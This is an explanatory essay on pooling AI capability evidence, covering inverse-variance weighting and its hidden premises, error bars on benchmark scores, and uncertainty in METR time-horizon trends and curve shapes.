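# Combining Evidence About AI Capabilities Without Understating Uncertainty

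## Weighting sources by their stated precision

Analysts usually combine several sources to judge how capable AI systems are, how fast they improve and how dangerous they may become. These might include a trend across past models, a test of the newest one and a survey of people who follow the field. When each source has a margin of error, a standard statistical method is to take a weighted average in which more precise sources count for more, and to calculate the average's margin of error from theirs. Physicists combine laboratory measurements of a constant this way, and medical researchers combine clinical trials, a practice called meta-analysis. *AI Cartography* (2026), a study of the abilities that underlie scores on AI benchmarks, also combines repeated estimates this way, giving less weight to those with larger errors.

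The combined figure always has a higher stated precision than any of the figures that went into it. The added precision is justified only under conditions that AI evidence often fails to meet.

### Trends, evaluation results and expert estimates

A capability trend is a curve that researchers fit to the results of successive models. The best-known trends track the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure at METR, a non-profit research organisation that tests advanced AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity,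 and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. For some tasks it lacks reliable human times and uses other estimates. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to these successes and failures, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the AI itself usually works several times faster than the human did.

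The doubling time is how long the time horizon of the best models takes to double. Modest differences in it matter a good deal because growth compounds. A doubling time of 8 months multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year, and one of 3 months multiplies it by 16. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, appeared on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the current doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

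The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also measures horizons for cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a target system. It has tested leading models since November 2023 in fields that matter to national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's February 2026 estimate of the doubling time as 4.7 months, down from 8 months three months earlier.

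An evaluation result describes one model at one moment, such as its test score, the number of attacks it completed on a simulated network, or its time horizon. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours at 50% success, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A trend is a series of such results, so a trend and the results behind it are not separate bodies of evidence.

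Expert estimates are judgements expressed as a probability, a quantity or a date. Many of the estimates in circulation come from two projects of the Forecasting Research Institute. One was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Williams and the organisers count 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The tournament's 172 questions covered AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The organisers recall in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that they wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could change each other's forecasts, and whether accuracy on short-run questions was correlated with any particular view of long-run risk.

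The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed a standing panel since 2025, sometimes repeating questions to see whether opinions have changed. The panel has over 330 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry, and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, assuming this happens before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

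### Standard errors and intervals

An estimate is a source's single best figure for an unknown quantity. Its standard error measures how much that figure would vary if the researchers repeated the whole procedure on fresh data, and is the standard deviation of the estimates they would get. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of many repetitions. When errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Stated precision is how exact an estimate is according to its source, expressed as a standard error or a 95% interval.

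An interval can be converted into a standard error. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161. If this is a 95% interval, its 54-day width equals 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is about 14 days. Expert forecasts can be converted in a similar way. The middle half of a normal distribution spans 1.35 standard deviations, so the LEAP experts' range from 2039 to 2065 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 19 years.

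Converting METR's interval and the LEAP range to standard errors treats them alike, although they measure different things. METR's interval comes from resampling its tasks and runs and describes how much the estimate depends on which ones were included, while the LEAP range describes what people believe. Some intervals also convert poorly. An interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12 is lopsided even on a logarithmic scale, so no single standard error describes it well.

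### The formulas

Suppose there are several sources, numbered by i, each with an estimate xᵢ and a stated standard error sᵢ. Inverse-variance weighting gives each source a weight of one over the square of its standard error:

wᵢ = 1 / sᵢ²

The pooled estimate is the weighted mean,

pooled mean = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

and its standard error is

pooled standard error = 1 / √(Σ wᵢ)

where Σ means the sum over all sources.

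Weighting each source by the inverse square of its standard error minimizes the variance of the average when the errors are independent. If source i has standard error sᵢ and share aᵢ, with shares that add up to one, the variance of the average (the square of its standard error) is the sum of aᵢ²sᵢ². This variance changes at the rate 2aᵢsᵢ² as source i's share changes. If two sources have different rates, moving a small amount of share from the one with the higher rate to the other lowers the variance. At the minimum, all the rates are therefore equal, which happens only when every aᵢ is proportional to 1/sᵢ².

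Suppose two sources have standard errors of 1 and 2. Their simple average has a standard error of 1.12, which is worse than using the better source alone. Inverse-variance weighting gives the better source four fifths of the weight and lowers the standard error to 0.89, so a noisy source still helps if it gets little enough weight.

Weighting unbiased, independent estimates of one quantity by the inverse of their variances gives the weighted average with the smallest variance. If the errors are also normal, this average is the value that makes the observed estimates most probable, and a Bayesian analysis with a flat prior gives the same mean and standard error. The analyst also doesn't have to make a personal judgement about which sources to trust. These merits explain why people use this method.

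### Five invented sources

The following numbers are invented. Five sources estimate the doubling time of the AI time horizon, in months:

| Source | Estimate | Standard error | Weight | Weight × estimate | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.5 | 4.00 | 12.00 | 16.6% |
| B | 4 | 0.3 | 11.11 | 44.44 | 46.1% |
| C | 5 | 0.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 16.6% |
| D | 6 | 0.5 | 4.00 | 24.00 | 16.6% |
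| E | 8 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 4.1% |
| Total | | | 24.11 | 108.44 | 100% |

The pooled mean is 108.44 / 24.11 = 4.50 months. The pooled standard error is 1 / √24.11 = 0.204 months. The 95% interval is 4.50 ± 1.96 × 0.204, or about 4.1 to 4.9 months.

None of the five estimates lies inside the pooled interval. The closest are source B's estimate of 4, below it, and source C's estimate of 5, above it. The 95% intervals reported by sources A (2.0 to 4.0), D (5.0 to 7.0) and E (6.0 to 10.0) do not overlap it. Someone who plans by the pooled interval expects the time horizon to grow between 5.5-fold and 7.6-fold in a year, although the five estimates imply anything from 2.8-fold to 16-fold.

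The numbers are invented but realistic in size. Published doubling times range from about 2.9 months (METR's figure for the period since 2024) to 8 months (AISI's earlier estimate), depending on the tasks, the years and the success rate. METR's 131-day estimate has a standard error close to the 0.5 used for sources A, C and D.

The interval is narrow because the formula for the pooled standard error uses only the stated errors sᵢ, not the estimates xᵢ, so disagreement among the sources does not widen it. *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024) makes this point about the standard method in general, noting that the spread of the data may well exceed the stated errors. In the example, if source A reported 1 month instead of 3 and source D reported 8 months instead of 6, the two changes would cancel in the mean, and the interval of 4.1 to 4.9 months would not change.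 The interval would also be the same if all five sources reported exactly 4.5 months.

The pooled interval narrows even when a new source disagrees with all the earlier ones. A sixth source at 12 months, with a standard error of 1.0, would raise the pooled mean to 4.8 months and cut the pooled standard error from 0.204 to 0.200.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) splits the variation in AI experts' LEAP forecasts into the uncertainty each expert expresses and the disagreement between experts, and finds that each makes up roughly half. A margin of error based only on the uncertainty within each forecast therefore leaves out the disagreement, which is about half of the variation.

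### Four premises

There is nothing wrong with the arithmetic. An interval of 4.1 to 4.9 months is the right answer if four things are true:

1. The stated errors are complete: each covers everything that could make its source wrong.
2. All sources measure the same quantity.
3. Their errors are independent.
4. The sources are neither selected nor biased in common.

If these premises held, the five estimates in the example would almost never be this far apart. Sources A and D differ by 3 months, more than four times the standard error of their difference (0.71 months). So at least one premise is false, and the formula's output does not show this.

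Sources need to state their full error because stated errors determine both the weights and the width of the pooled interval. Halving a source's stated error quadruples its weight relative to the others. Suppose source B's error were really 0.6 months and its researchers had overlooked half of it. With the correct figure, its share of the weight would drop from 46% to 18%, and the pooled interval would become 4.3 to 5.3 months. Inverse-variance weighting therefore favours sources that omit more of their error. Some evidence about AI is known to have such omissions. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exactly known. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the intervals for individual models' horizons by 14%, but doubling times moved by less than 10%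 in every variant of the analysis. This omission therefore has little effect on the trend, though other omissions are possible.

It is natural to assume that all sources measure the same quantity when that quantity is a physical constant, but "the doubling time of AI capability" is less clearly defined. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months is for cybersecurity tasks at 80% success, with a cap on how much text the model may process per task. AISI compares this with a figure of 4.2 months that it derived from METR's results on software tasks, and takes the closeness as support. Two different quantities can move together, but then the agreement is a finding about both, and their average is not an estimate of either. METR's own target has also shifted. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and it concluded that the new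 tasks probably reflect a slightly different underlying trend. Random-effects pooling is designed for such cases and adds a variance for real differences between sources.

The derivation above assumes independence when it adds the variances, meaning that knowing the error of one source gives no clue to the error of another. If errors are correlated, each further source adds less new information than the formula implies. METR's two task sets show how easily errors can become correlated, since 155 of the 228 tasks in the newer set came from the older one. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, rejected the more common meta-analytic models because they assume independent results, and its data did not fit that assumption.

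Selection and shared bias are harder to detect, because they can leave the sources in good agreement. If every source overstates the doubling time by one month, the pooled mean does too, and adding more sources only narrows the interval around the wrong value. ErnestScribbler suggests a possible shared bias that the available data could neither confirm nor rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, its measured doubling time would be off, and the same could happen to anyone who recruits in the same way. As for selection, METR warns readers not to treat its published horizons as a complete record of the most capable models. Sometimes the company under study chooses what becomes public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared confidential material with METR about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research,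 then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, to withhold information that could help other developers, is unrelated to making progress look fast or slow, but outsiders who pool the remaining evidence are still using a sample that Anthropic chose.

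## What the error bar on an evaluation result covers

Inverse-variance weighting assumes that every stated error is accurate. For an evaluation result, that error usually reflects chance variation in which questions or tasks were in the test and in whether the model succeeded on them. It rarely includes the uncertainty from the evaluators' choices of prompt, tools, computing budget and statistical model, although another team could reasonably have chosen differently and published a different number.

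### Benchmark scores

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger set that the test could have contained. The score then estimates the model's success rate on that larger set, and its standard error is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 61% to 79%.

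Asking every question several times and averaging the answers makes the score more precise, but it doesn't remove the variance that comes from the choice of questions. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question four times instead of once halves the score's variance, and no number of repeats reduces it by more than two thirds.

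The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and in many benchmarks they are not. A reading test may ask 15 questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage will tend to get many of them wrong, so the fifteenth question adds little to what the first few have shown. Clustered standard errors allow for this:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

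SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers all such pairs, counting each pair in both orders. If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, most of the products are positive and the error grows.

Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ratio was 1.88 on a set of maths problems translated into several languages, and only 1.10 on another reading test. An analyst who pooled the DROP score using its ordinary standard error would give it about nine times its proper weight.

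Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, keeps the number of questions fixed and varies only how closely they are related. The benchmark GSM-Symbolic uses templates to generate many variants of each maths problem. Qiu repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems and scored a small maths model on them. The standard deviation of the score across tests was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the test had ten variants from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about 13.5 points wide, but its coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true value) fell from 99% to 51%.

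A standard formula from survey research predicts the damage. If each group has m questions, and the correlation between scores in the same group is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from separate questions. With ten variants per template, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so the standard error grows by the square root of that, 2.77. This raises the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the 9.2 that Qiu measured. The 100 problems provide about as much information as 13 unrelated ones.

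Grouping does less harm when the groups resemble each other. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and ρ is typically below 0.04. Taking 40 tasks from only two projects raises the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. But so few groups provide hardly any evidence of how much groups differ. When Qiu resampled whole groups, which serves the same purpose as a clustered error, the intervals from two projects covered the true score only 53% of the time. Using the ρ estimated from other models' published results brought coverage back to about 95%.

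### Small test sets

An interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Tests of advanced abilities often have too few questions for this approximation, because good questions are expensive to write and check. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true success rates. Even with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

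The method fails if a model answers everything correctly. With 20 correct answers out of 20, p is 1 and the standard error is zero. Under inverse-variance weighting, a source with a standard error of zero gets infinite weight, so the other sources have no effect on the result. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which includes a possible success rate if the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors of it, with the standard error calculated from that possible rate instead of the observed score. For 20 out of 20, the interval is 84% to 100%. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats all success rates as equally likely gives almost the same range.

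Clustered standard errors do not make error bars reliable for small tests with related questions. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only intervals from a Bayesian model of the question groups had the right coverage at every sample size. The comparison favoured that model because the simulated data followed its assumptions, but Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than intervals based on a normal approximation when the prior was wrong.

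*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a general tool of this kind, built by researchers at AISI. It uses hierarchical models, in which repeated attempts are grouped by question, questions by subdomain and subdomains by domain. The model estimates all the levels together, so the estimate for each domain also draws on results from the others. This moves the estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the domain has little data of its own. The method is designed for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which are common because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. The analyst has to choose starting assumptions and check that the computation has settled on an answer.

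### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizons also start from passes and failures, but turning these into hours takes several more steps. Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, describes the calculation and audits it. The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. For each AI, METR assumes that the chance of completing a task that takes a human time t is

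P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so with a slope of 0.6 it is a tenth of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 roughly fits this ratio, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

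METR chooses the h and β that make the AI's actual successes and failures most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size so that large families don't dominate. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times as much, as it would with equal weights.

The interval comes from a bootstrap, a method that imitates repeating the study by resampling the data. METR draws families at random, allowing the same family to come up more than once. It then draws tasks within each family, and attempts within each task, in the same way. It recalculates the weights, fits the curve again and records the new horizon. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval.

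The time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He noted that intervals had historically spanned about a factor of two in each direction and were widening as models approached the limits of the suite. None of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours, so the 66-hour upper end of Opus 4.6's interval depends on extending the curve beyond any task METR has tested.

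Drawing whole families and tasks matters because repeated attempts at one task are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs. An AI's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent and the fitted curves correct. METR reports a similar pattern for GPT-5, which always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon and always failed at another third. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts would all agree only 3% of the time. Running the same tasks again therefore adds little information, so narrower intervals require new tasks.

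### What METR's interval leaves out

Barry estimated how much various choices and errors matter, and Kwa added an estimate for the rules used to calculate human times.

| Source of error | In the published interval? | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Yes | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Including publicly available tasks | Only as chance variation between tasks | Usually 5–10%, but 40% for Opus 4.6 |
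| Shape of the success curve | No | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Noise in human task times | No | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, with a plausible range of 0–60% |
| Rules for calculating human times | No | Could exceed a factor of 1.25 |

The choice of tasks contributes most to the error bar, and a few tasks can change the result a lot. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and Barry found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. He suspects that the drop mainly shows how noisy a horizon is when it depends on so few tasks. If training on public solutions had raised the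 score, that would be a bias, which resampling would not remove.

The shape of the curve also matters because failures on short tasks can raise the estimated horizon. A steep logistic curve implies almost certain success on very short tasks, but AIs occasionally fail easy ones. These few failures make the fitted curve shallower, which raises predicted success on long tasks, where there are few results to correct it. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better. A penalty in METR's code had made the curves even shallower, and correcting that mistake in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

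Human task times are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks without a usable human time, 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To estimate this effect, Barry added noise to the task times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes on the full suite and 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks only. The second figure is almost exactly the lower end of METR's published interval. The extrapolation is rough, because adding as much noise as Barry thinks the times already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

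Widening the intervals, as ErnestScribbler did, is therefore only part of the correction. Noise in the times can also move the estimate itself.

Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the estimates inside METR's very wide intervals. This is reassuring for anyone who needs only a rough reading of a single horizon, but the intervals can still understate the error. Suppose a 95% interval extends a factor of two in each direction, and the method tends to give estimates that should be 30% lower. The corrected figure is still well inside the interval, but on a logarithmic scale the bias is about one standard error, which lowers the interval's coverage to about 83%. Most of the alternatives Barry tried lower the 50% horizon, so it would be wrong to treat their effects as random errors that cancel out.

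Some estimates do fall outside the intervals under a different model. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AIs by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this with a flexible curve, shared by all the AIs, that converts human time into difficulty. Their curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AIs, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

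The new curve substantially changed the estimates for six older AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. It predicted held-out results better than the simpler model on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used, although for most individual AIs the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so Barry's earlier conclusion still holds for the models people now argue about. The reanalysis matters more for comparisons across years, and so for the shape of growth over time.

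Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a general ability score for each AI, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's horizons may therefore measure relative ability well even where they poorly estimate the length of task an AI can complete.

METR's intervals also apply only to the kind of task in its suite. Kwa reports that the same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually, a difference that resampling software tasks could not have produced.

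### Prompts and tools

An AI that works on a task in many steps runs inside a harness (or scaffold), the software that gives the model its instructions, lets it use tools and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming test SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own, Claude Code. With 500 independent tasks and a score near 50%, the binomial standard error is 2.2 points. With 5,000 tasks, it would be 0.7 points and the result would get ten times the weight in a pooled estimate, but the extra tasks would not remove a 9.5-point gap between harnesses.

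Part of any such gap may be chance, since most published comparisons run each combination of model and harness only once. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard programming tasks, a median of 13% of outcomes changed when they switched harness, and the median was the same when they reran the same setup. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between harnesses in eight of twelve comparisons.

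The exceptions were large and depended on the model. With one model, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two, apparently because it did not continue responses that hit a length limit. With another model, it scored 14 points higher than one of them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) shows a similar pattern for three models in three harnesses. The harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in outcomes across 642 tasks, compared with 32% for the task, yet one model scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two. A correction based on the average effect would therefore be close to zero and would miss these large differences.

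Small tests make these effects look larger. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the agent's strategy moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points, but the test had only 15 tasks, so the difference was four tasks. Rerunning another model with no changes moved its score by 13 points, or two tasks.

Evidence on prompt wording alone is thinner. *Augur* (2026), which describes a system for rehearsing product and policy decisions, reports that three versions of the system's underlying model scored between 54.5% and 72.7% with the prompt used in the product. With a generic prompt, they gave answers outside the five permitted options and accuracy fell sharply, in one version from 72.7% to 0%. The test had only 11 cases, and the models failed on format rather than judgement, but a benchmark that grades answers automatically would still have recorded the failure as inability.

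### Token budgets

Evaluators also limit how many tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) a model may use on a task. Changing this limit can affect the result more than all the sources of error that the published interval covers. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The measured trend in progress was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

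A low token limit especially distorts time horizons because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that the minimum number of tokens needed to solve a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and they count as failures. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

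The effect of a larger compute budget varies by subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with compute limits between ten and a thousand times the usual ones. Larger budgets improved results substantially in cybersecurity, advanced mathematics and command-line work, but AISI reports that on a medical benchmark every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Newer models generally gained more from large budgets than older ones, so a fixed limit can understate the newest models' capabilities most. The size of the gain also depends on the test's rules. Allowing models to submit repeated answers helped on every benchmark, and telling them whether an answer was correct helped most on some.

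A token limit that is too low biases results in one direction, so a wider error bar does little to correct it. METR's July 2026 note on metrics of model ability suggests that a raw score is fine if further spending hardly changes it, but that otherwise the measure must account for spending. An analyst can do this by pooling only results with similar budgets, or by treating ability at 2.5 million and at 50 million tokens as separate quantities. METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens, so its horizon estimates are probably less affected than AISI's February estimate of the doubling time, which used the 2.5-million-token limit throughout.

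## How certain a capability trend is

A doubling time comes from the slope of a line through the horizons of successive models. For each model that led the field when it came out, METR takes the logarithm of the horizon and regresses it on the release date:

log₂ h = a + b × d

Here h is the horizon and d is the release date in months, so b is the number of doublings per month and 1/b is the doubling time. A straight line on this logarithmic scale means exponential growth.

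METR also uses its bootstrap to calculate the interval around the doubling time. That interval is accurate only if growth was exponential and the analyst chose the right start date for the trend line. Adding more tasks would narrow the interval but wouldn't test either condition.

### The fitting period

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR fitted the trend line to three overlapping periods, using both its old and new task sets. The new estimate for the period since 2019 uses the old horizons for models from before 2023.

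| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

On the new tasks, the interval for the trend since 2023 contains neither of the other two estimates. The differences between the three estimates grow quickly with extrapolation. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the new tasks. Extending the three trends thirteen months from there, to the end of 2026, gives horizons of about 22, 43 and 118 hours. The ends of the published interval give 29 and 69 hours.

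If progress sped up in 2024, when companies began training models to reason step by step, a trend fitted to a longer period will underestimate the current pace. But only 11 models in the new data led the field at release, and a trend fitted only to the period since 2024 would use even fewer, too few to distinguish a temporary burst from a lasting change.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. He concluded that August that progress was somewhat faster than before, but not much. Five months later, METR's estimate for the whole period since 2024 was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new ones. The doubling time in cybersecurity also depends on the starting date. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers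 find*, the research firm Lyptus measured a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

Part of the acceleration could come from measuring tasks by how long they take humans. As Nguyen and Fithian found, tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AIs, so models can cross that range with little extra ability. The best models crossed it in 2024. METR's horizons rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a doubling time of less than three months. Over the next nine months, well above that range, they rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, doubling every 3.7 months. That is slower, but still almost twice as fast as the trend since 2019, so the 2-to-30-minute range explains only some of the acceleration.

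When an analyst pools a trend with other evidence, the choice of period can matter more than the stated error. The estimates for the three periods have a standard deviation of 54 days, while the trend since 2023 has a stated standard error of about 14 days. The periods overlap and were not chosen at random, so 54 days is only a rough guide to the uncertainty about where to start. An analyst who included that uncertainty along with the stated error would give the trend about a sixteenth of the weight that the stated error alone implies.

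### The shape of the curve

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested how well the data can determine the shape of growth. His model jointly estimates each AI's ability and each task's difficulty, as exam boards do for students and questions. A task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time it takes a human, plus a random part, because tasks of equal length are not equally hard. He then tried four functions relating ability to release date.

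The linear version is ordinary exponential growth in the horizon. In the quadratic version each doubling takes less time than the one before. A power-law curve can bend either way, and a saturating curve eventually levels off. All four fitted METR's results about equally well, both in their predictions for held-out data and in how closely predicted success rates matched actual ones. They gave very different dates for reaching long horizons at 50% success:

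| Curve | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

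Some forecasters treat a time horizon of 125 years as the point at which AI could fully take over coding. That is 1,500 times a one-month horizon, or 10.6 doublings. Those doublings take 46 months on the linear curve and 25 on the quadratic curve, although the two curves match over the range METR has measured so far.

Each interval in the table is correct only if its curve is correct. Even if the curves are correct, the intervals are too narrow, as Moss acknowledges, because he treated human task times as exactly known.

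He also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date. His estimate of that date barely moved from the prior, the range he had assumed before looking at the data, so METR's results contained almost no information about it.

With METR's older models added, the four curves still fitted about equally well, but the older results introduced a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed closely. A METR researcher replied that over the whole range since 2019 he would expect the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law to fit best.

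Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth was instead slowing. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, had already passed in June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison is biased towards the S-curve, as they partly concede. The S-curve has an extra parameter, and they fitted it by minimising errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimises errors in the logarithm. Errors measured in minutes come mostly from the few models with the longest horizons.

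New data soon contradicted the simple S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, which here was June 2025. The best models then had horizons of about an hour and a half to two hours, so the ceiling was roughly three to four hours. Two weeks after the paper appeared in early February 2026, METR published an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 with a 95% interval that starts at 5.3 hours.

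Ge and his colleagues also proposed a more complex model, in which basic ability and reasoning each follow an S-curve and multiply together. It stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then fell below it. Both models estimated their ceilings from existing data, which is METR's main objection to fitting S-curves. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data produce very different ceilings.

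### Averaging over curves

An analyst who cannot choose between curves can give each one a probability and combine their forecasts. If curve k has probability pₖ, mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ, the combined forecast has mean μ = Σ pₖμₖ and variance

Σ pₖσₖ² + Σ pₖ(μₖ − μ)²

The first sum is the average uncertainty within the curves, and the second is the variance between them.

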